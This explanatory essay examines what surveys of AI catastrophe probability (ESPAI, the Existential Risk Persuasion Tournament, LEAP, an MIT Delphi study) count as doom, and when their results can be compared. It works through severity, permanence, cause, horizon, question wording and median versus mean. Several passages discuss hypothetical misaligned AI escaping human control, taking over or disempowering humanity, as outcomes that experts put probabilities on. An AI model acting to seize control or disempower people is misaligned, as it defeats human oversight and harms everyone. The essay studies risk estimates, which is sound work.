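# What surveys of AI catastrophe probability count as catastrophe, and when their results can be compared

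## What is a probability of AI doom a probability of?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In May and June 2026, the median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated that, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies.

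A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophic outcome, which they usually leave undefined. The two estimates above describe different events, though they look like agreement. Hubinger's event leaves nobody alive by about 2036, while the panel's would occur if about 800 million people died at any time this century, even if the other seven billion rebuilt. Other public estimates are even less specific. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which leaves listeners to decide almost entirely for themselves what event he means.

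A probability of AI doom is subjective: it measures one person's confidence that an event will happen, not how often it has happened. The event is a set of possible futures, and the outcome definition is the wording that specifies which futures count. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's discovery that many expert forecasters are too vague to be held to account. A pundit might predict a "currency crisis" without saying what would qualify as one, or by when. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. As Harford points out, waiting is not much use if the forecast is that everyone will die, but the first two steps still apply. Applying them to AI doom requires more detail, mainly about five features: severity, permanence, cause, horizon and condition.

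### The five features of an outcome definition

Severity is how bad the outcome is, in deaths, lost welfare or lost control. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute repeats with AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave only 5% to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, even though that question assumed rapid progress, which raised the answers.

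Permanence is whether the loss can ever be reversed. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential ones, after which humanity never regains its full potential. Its existential category includes extinction, but also permanent losses that need not kill anyone, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, or disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide their collective future. In September 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), which describes an event by its permanence rather than by a number of deaths. "Existential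 risk" can also have a narrower meaning. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the usual abbreviation, "x-risk", to mean only extinction by AI, which is a much smaller set of futures than Grey and Segerie's.

Definitions also differ in the role AI must play in the catastrophe. The broadest count any disaster to which AI contributed. Narrower ones count only misuse, where people use AI to cause harm, or only loss of control, where a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) escapes their control. The choice can greatly change one person's estimate. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay arguing against a book that treats doom as near certain, gives a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and maybe 8% that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other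 ways. The essay labels only the 2.6% as p(doom), but a definition that included both routes would raise the figure to about 10%.

Broad wordings also make results hard to interpret. When LEAP asked about a catastrophe on the same scale from any source, again by 2100 and assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert said 15%, compared with 10% for AI. Forecasters who attributed much of the total to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and considered the non-AI routes substantial risks. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger therefore comes from different interpretations of "caused by AI".

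The horizon is the date or period by which the outcome must occur. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert put the probability of the 10%-of-humanity catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so the same panel's estimate for the same event varied tenfold with the horizon. Retelling a forecast can also change its horizon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the horizon from ten years to about four.

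The last element is the condition, an assumption that the question tells the respondent to make. LEAP's 10% by 2100 assumes rapid progress, and it drops to 2% if progress is slow. A single word can also add a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event, for which the organisers took a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers and added "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, while the researchers' median had been 5%. The two medians don't show how much of that gap is due to the extra word, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, the answer format was different and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. The paper lists all of these as likely reasons for the gap.

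### Composite outcomes and nesting

Many definitions describe a composite outcome, which counts as having happened if any one of several events, called its components, happens. Suppose a travel insurance policy covers a "disrupted trip", meaning a cancelled flight, a lost suitcase or a delay of more than three hours, and the insurer reports that 20% of trips meet this definition. A traveller cannot tell from that figure how likely she is to be stranded by a cancelled flight, because long delays alone might account for 17 of the 20 percentage points.

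In AI surveys, the components of a composite outcome can differ much more. The Harvard organisers borrowed their question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. LEAP's 62% is also for a composite, of 50 deaths or $100 billion. MIT Sloan reports another "more than 10%" result, in which experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely, on current trajectories, to cause a catastrophe, a term that covers both a million deaths and $100 billion in losses.

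Some events lie wholly inside others, and then probability theory puts them in order. If every case of A is also a case of B, one coherent person cannot give A the higher probability. The arithmetic is short:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A)

The second term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. Outcomes that stand in this relation are nested.

Human extinction would also count as "more than 10% of people die". LEAP's event occurs if, in any five-year period, more than 10% of the people alive at the start are dead by the end, and in the five years ending in extinction, all of them are. So an expert who gives LEAP's event a 10% probability can consistently give extinction any probability from 0 to 10%, provided that both questions specify the same cause, time horizon and condition.

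The rule lets us compare the two estimates at the top. Hubinger gives extinction within a decade a probability of more than 10%. To be coherent, he must also give more than 10% to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2036, and at least as much by 2050, since the later deadline includes everything that happens before the earlier one. LEAP's median expert gives that event 5% by 2050, even in the rapid-progress scenario. The two estimates sounded alike, but they differ by at least a factor of two on the same event, and possibly by much more.

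The rule often doesn't apply because neither definition contains the other. For example, "extinction or permanent disempowerment" and "more than 10% of people die" overlap, but a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies meets only the first definition, and a plague that kills more than 10% of people but from which the survivors recover meets only the second. A person can therefore rate either one as more probable without being inconsistent. The rule also doesn't determine whether an estimate made under a condition should be higher or lower than one made without it.

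### Same number, different forecast

Suppose four people consider what AI will have done by 2100 and divide the possibilities into three. (The people and their numbers are invented.)

| | Extinction | Survival with permanent disempowerment | Neither | Counts as doom | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 60% | 30% | extinction only | 10% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 9.5% | 90% | either | 10% |
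| Carla | 2% | 28% | 70% | extinction only | 2% |
| Dev | 2% | 28% | 70% | either | 30% |

Ana rates extinction twenty times as likely as Ben does, and she expects humanity to lose control of its future, which Ben thinks very unlikely. They would probably still think they agreed. Carla and Dev believe exactly the same things, but their stated probabilities of doom differ by a factor of fifteen.

People disagree about whether disempowerment counts as doom. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum poll about artificial general intelligence (AGI), around 80% of respondents said it did not. The percentage means little with only 21 answers, but the answers do show that respondents disagreed. Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that, of two people with the same p(doom), one may be thinking of machines that strip humans for their atoms, and the other of a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies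 and everyone may even live very well. Barnard adds that preventing these outcomes would plausibly require different interventions.

The probability that a takeover by misaligned AI would cause literal extinction matters when interpreting surveys. Raising it from 10% to 90% multiplies the extinction estimate by nine but leaves the takeover estimate unchanged. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that on typical worldviews this difference should not change anyone's actions much. That may be right for someone deciding whether to work against takeover, who has enough reason to do so at either probability.

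Estimates of different events are incommensurable in the limited sense that their sources give no common scale for comparing them, though sometimes one extra number is enough to build one. In the comments on a *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* from February 2026, a participant who posts as Buck puts the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Buck also mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover, if it happens, has around a 25% chance of ending in literal extinction. Multiplying these gives roughly a 9% chance of takeover followed by extinction. The ten-year limit applies only to the takeover, because Greenblatt allows 300 years after it for the extinction to happen. Most published p(doom)s don't come with enough information to make this kind of conversion.

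### Median and mean

A survey also has to combine many answers into one number, such as the median (the middle answer when they are ranked) or the mean (their sum divided by how many there are). If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. If the last person had answered 20% instead, the mean would fall to 7.6% but the median would still be 5%.

In ESPAI's 2023 round, the 1,321 researchers who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Most answers were low, but a minority of very high ones pulled the mean to three times the median, so a headline could accurately report the result as either 5% or 16%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares these results with the answers of 241 language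 models to the same question. The models' answers had no tail of very high values. The middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the median (10.0%) and mean (10.2%) were nearly equal.

The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, but it stays the same however high the most worried respondents' answers are. The mean takes those answers into account, so a few people can shift it. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more, and the mean was 34%, compared with a median of 25%.

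Neither statistic corrects for people reading the question differently. The safety leaders gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and their comments show that they understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that keeps many of them. A third found the term hard to define, and wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

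## What did the surveys that join extinction with disempowerment ask?

Surveys have asked about extinction and comparable losses in one question since at least 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom ran the poll they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited about 550 people who work on AI or its philosophy, and asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% over five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

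The form defined HLMI but not existential catastrophe. Respondents who knew Bostrom's writing may have counted permanent losses that leave humans alive, while others may have counted only extinction.

The 170 respondents gave this category a mean probability of 18%, but the four groups in the poll differed a lot. The mean was 24% among people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the hundred most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. Conference-goers supplied 115 of the 170 responses, so the 18% mostly reflects their views. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of them, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence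 misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

An older poll they cite asked about loss of control without mentioning extinction. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, most of the others thought it was substantial, and a few thought it was overwhelming.

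### How ESPAI's questions developed

AI Impacts reused the five-way question in 2016 for the first ESPAI, which had 352 respondents, with two changes. HLMI now meant that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much higher bar than being able to do most professions. The worst category became "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The "e.g." makes extinction only one example of the category, whereas the term in Müller and Bostrom's brackets had named the whole category.

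The median for this category was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Zhang and colleagues offered 524 machine learning researchers the same categories in a 2019 survey and found a lower median of 2%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the group most like ESPAI's respondents is the most-cited authors, whose mean of 8% is close to ESPAI's 9% a decade later. That may be a coincidence, since only 29 of those authors replied and they were assuming a less capable machine.

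In 2022 AI Impacts added a second kind of question, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ* that the team wanted to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people are still alive. The word "similarly" restricts disempowerment to losses as permanent and severe as extinction, but respondents have to decide which losses those are. A respondent who thinks that people kept as contented pets have lost everything that matters will include that future, while one who thinks that nothing is as bad as everyone's death will give a probability for extinction alone.

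The third round, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), was much larger. The team found email addresses for 92% of the people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Nearly every respondent answered the five-way question. At the end of the survey, each also received one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. About half saw the version that attributes the outcome to "future AI advances". A quarter saw one that attributes it to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the last quarter saw the first version with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

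| Outcome in the 2023 round | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

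These numbers don't measure general pessimism, since 68% of respondents to the five-way question thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad category. The medians for the five categories add up to only 75%, so they don't describe the views of any one typical researcher.

AI Impacts has also published the results of a 2024 round, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, is still the largest of the four.

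### Why a narrower outcome got a higher probability

A catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe that AI advances could cause, so it cannot be more probable than the broader category. Yet the median answer to the control question was twice as high as the median answer to the broader question, and the mean was higher too. The same thing had happened in 2022, when the control question had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%, compared with 5% and 15.7% for the broader question.

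No individual was being inconsistent here, because each person saw only one version. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though. The preprint of the paper, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released under the same title, gives standard deviations of 26 percentage points for the control version and 23 for the general one. The standard error of the difference between the two means is therefore

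√(26²/661 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The actual difference is 3.2 points, about 2.7 times as large. If both versions drew the same answers, random assignment would produce a gap that big in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose a number between 5% and 10%. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general version and 51% for the control version, and that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

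The question may have made the catastrophe easier to believe by describing a way for it to happen. People often rate a detailed story as more likely than an event within it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may instead have read the question as conditional: if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that extinction or disempowerment follows? They could give a higher answer to that question without contradicting themselves. The published figures fit both explanations.

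By comparison, the deadline had little effect. Limiting the outcome to the next 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. A time limit should lower the estimate, but this drop is small enough to be chance. Either the researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

### Why the broadest category got the lowest mean

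"Extremely bad" should cover extinction, any disempowerment that is as bad as extinction, and other terrible outcomes, so one would expect respondents to give it at least as much probability as they gave in the questions about extinction or disempowerment. Its mean was 9%, while the means for those questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. This time the tension is within individuals' own answers, because almost everyone answered both kinds of question.

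The assumption about HLMI makes the result stranger. Only the five-way question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Suppose that nothing short of HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, and write C for the catastrophe and H for the existence of HLMI. Then

P(C) = P(H) × P(C | H) ≤ P(C | H)

so removing the assumption could only lower a coherent person's answer, or leave it unchanged. In fact the general version, which did not include the assumption, had a mean almost twice as high.

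Several things might reconcile the answers. Some respondents may expect less capable AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by helping a group to engineer a virus. Others may regard permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad", a category that received a mean of 18%. That would fit the disagreement over whether disempowerment counts as doom. The format probably matters too, since respondents who must divide 100% among five categories have less to give each one than respondents asked about only one. The order of the questions might also matter, because respondents reached the one about extinction or disempowerment only at the end, after many others about AI's future.

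Grace and colleagues note that the medians for the two kinds of question are close, and tentatively suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or similar disempowerment. The means make this hard to accept as it stands, because respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a higher average probability than the "extremely bad" category that, on this reading, includes them. At least some respondents must have had different futures in mind, or changed their estimates when the format changed.

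### Objections to the survey

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results, headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from researchers, including some whom AI Impacts had invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because, he said, many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to having to assume that HLMI will be built. That objection is fair to raise about the five-way question, but it does not apply to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which do not require that assumption and produced higher means.

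Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. One version of the question does outline a mechanism, and it received the highest estimates. Adding more detail about the mechanism might therefore raise the estimates, whether or not it improved their quality.

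Another complaint, from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. AI Impacts did find that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general. But this hardly affected the result, since 59% of those who responded gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field. The effect of omitting the ethics conferences is harder to assess, because nobody knows how the researchers who publish there would have answered.

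A survey from University College London raised a more basic doubt about whether researchers think much about extinction at all. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 about their values, their visions for AI's future and the public's role in it, and first reported on the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They asked about researchers' concerns in an open-ended way instead of requesting a probability for a named catastrophe. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers "our survey suggests not", based on more than 4,000 responses.

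This is consistent with ESPAI. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and a researcher who thinks first of deepfakes can still put 5% on extinction or disempowerment when asked for a number. ESPAI's own respondents show the same pattern. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The rest of the top five were manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian control and economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not in the top five. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and these ratings do not separate the two.

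Grace also defends ESPAI's sample. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she notes that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, compared with ESPAI's 15%, and apparently excluded a fifth of its completed responses. A 15% response rate still leaves plenty of room for bias, so her better evidence is about the people who did respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. People who already worried about AI may have been keener to take part, but they did not produce the median for extinction or disempowerment, which was the same 5% among respondents who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little.

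### What four similar answers can and cannot establish

Grace's main reply to the complaint about wording is that four different questions produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. AI Impacts assigned different versions to respondents at random, so only about a quarter answered the question about the next 100 years. Some readers wrongly concluded that everyone else had skipped it. Because the assignment was random, each group should represent all the respondents, within sampling error. If the group with the 100-year limit has a median of 5%, the median respondent should give at least 5% to the same outcome with no limit. This result counts strongly against the idea that only a few AI researchers take these risks seriously.

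Every version of the question combines extinction with another outcome, so the different wordings don't show how the 5% divides between them.

Grace accepts this and lists it among the survey's most serious limitations. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She adds that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because people may associate extinction with quite different causes than disempowerment. Newspapers have simplified the results, but so have the journal paper, which discusses these answers under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and AI Impacts' summary page, which files them under "Human extinction".

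The medians are also more similar than the means, which range from 9% to 19.4%. A policymaker looking for an average probability could therefore get a figure about twice as high by choosing a different row of the same survey's table.

Stable answers can still be inaccurate, and elsewhere in the same survey small changes of wording made large differences. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

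Estimates of very small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how people are asked to answer. In another survey, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the same form. Grace doubts that ESPAI's respondents were overstating tiny probabilities in this way, because someone whose real guess was one in a million but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That is a good argument about the median, but it does not show that respondents who answered 5% had analyzed the question carefully, and Dietterich thinks few respondents did.

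### Who has used the wording since

Other surveys have since adopted the pairing of extinction and disempowerment, usually with some changes. The question the AI safety leaders answered in February 2026 is closest to ESPAI's version with the 100-year limit. Its deadline of 2100 is about 23 years earlier, which should lower the answers. But it omits the words "similarly" and "severe", so a permanent loss of power much milder than extinction also counts. As published, the question also doesn't specify a cause, so a respondent could have included a nuclear war that didn't involve AI.

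The leaders' median of 25% was still five times the median for the ESPAI version. Most of that difference probably comes from who answered. People who lead efforts to prevent such catastrophes often chose that work because they think the danger is high. Their knowledge of the subject might also justify higher estimates, and the survey results can't be used to tell whether this or their prior concern matters more. It is also impossible to tell how much of the 25% is extinction, since the leaders' comments show that they understood disempowerment in several incompatible ways.

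*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey by the event's Harvard organisers, kept ESPAI's general version almost unchanged but had the audience choose a range instead of entering a number. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean of 16.2% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The audience's median was about as high as its mean, so high estimates were common in the audience, whereas in ESPAI they came from a minority.

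The language models in Kauk's study gave a median of 10%, twice the researchers' median, but their answers are not an independent check on the researchers' answers. The models were trained on text that people wrote, very probably including news reports of ESPAI's 5% and the much higher numbers from some public figures. The models' answers are also close together, but this could result from training on much of the same text, so it doesn't show that the question has a clear meaning. The split between extinction and disempowerment is as uncertain in the models' 10% as in the researchers' 5%.

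## What do the surveys with death and damage thresholds ask?

A survey can avoid the argument over what counts as disempowerment by setting a threshold of deaths or financial damage instead. Three major studies have done this, with thresholds from 50 deaths to the death of nearly everyone.

### A tenth of humanity within five years

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. It counted humanity as extinct if the world's population fell below 5,000, so forecasters did not have to guess whether a few thousand survivors on a remote island would eventually die out.

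For AI, the institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. It set no condition on AI progress, so forecasters had to allow for the chance that powerful AI never arrives. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
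| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Unlike ESPAI's results, these separate extinction from lesser catastrophes. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth. These ratios are only a rough guide to any one forecaster's view, but both groups seem to have expected humanity to survive most AI catastrophes. Some of the arguments the teams recorded apply mainly to extinction. For example, some forecasters argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might only need to succeed once, and listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and technologies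 that don't yet exist among the possible means.

The threshold can also change which danger forecasters consider more likely. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. For extinction, meaning the death of nearly all of humanity, they gave AI the higher figure, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

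The institute also asked about catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction among the superforecasters, and 20% and 6% among experts from all fields.

The outcomes for the later dates won't be known for decades, so the institute rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a 3% probability of catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole, and a 0.24% probability of extinction, compared with 3%. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar notes, they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their scores may reflect familiarity rather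 than accuracy.

Some of the tournament's short-run questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side persuaded the other much, even though they had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments.

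Part of the superforecasters' low estimate for extinction comes from doubt that AI will become powerful enough in time. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Under this assumption, these superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Moving the deadline to 2200 raised the two groups' conditional estimates to 3% and 7%. The follow-up question didn't define extinction, though, so the change in wording may account for some of the difference.

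When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had assigned a low probability to an AI catastrophe.

### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10%-in-five-years definition again in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute surveys the panel's experts every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the same wave, the experts gave a 62% probability to a far smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050.

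The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% chance, slightly more than the experts did, and the median member of the public gave it 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had been much less worried than AI experts. The two panels had different members and the surveys were almost four years apart, but the contrast suggests that superforecasters are sceptical of extreme outcomes rather than of harm from AI in general.

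The institute also asked when the event would happen, if it happens at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough unconditional estimate:

62% × 50% = 31% by 2035

62% × 25% ≈ 16% by 2031

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A single passenger jet crash would count if AI caused it. The other threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the lower one.

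The institute asked for separate forecasts of that larger catastrophe, one assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and one assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts made without either assumption.

| Median expert's probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
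|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress makes the estimate five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The 10% at the start of the p(doom) discussion above is therefore twice the median expert's estimate, which doesn't assume rapid progress.

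The scenarios are demanding. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer on its own and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. When the panel began, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, according to *Introducing LEAP*. That leaves 49% for something in between. If m is the risk by 2100 in that middle case, the three parts should add up to the unconditional 5%:

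0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m = 5%

This gives an m of about 4.4%, which lies between the slow and rapid estimates, as it should. The check is loose because it combines averages with medians and takes the weights from an earlier survey, but it shows no sign that the experts' answers contradict one another.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the slow scenario assumes advances that people dispute. For example, the scenario includes progress in household robots, but forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. If the critic is right, someone who expects AI to improve less than this has no scenario to choose, and the 2% is not an estimate for a world in which AI stalls.

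Forecasters also attribute more of the total risk of catastrophe to AI when they assume faster progress. The institute divided each respondent's estimate for an AI catastrophe by their estimate for one from any cause. The median ratio among experts was about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

### Ten kinds of catastrophe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared AI risks, including many that would never kill a tenth of humanity. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to misaligned AI. Each expert rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge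 of, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might result over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the rubric that defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. Its top level reads, in slightly shortened form:

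| Kind of harm | What counts as "catastrophic" |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity |
| Infrastructure damage | Collapse across a continent or the world |
| Property damage | Destruction worth $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
| Financial loss | Economic collapse, with losses of $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
| Environmental damage | Devastation of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |
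| Toxic or malicious content | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
| Differential treatment | Systemic oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global human rights catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

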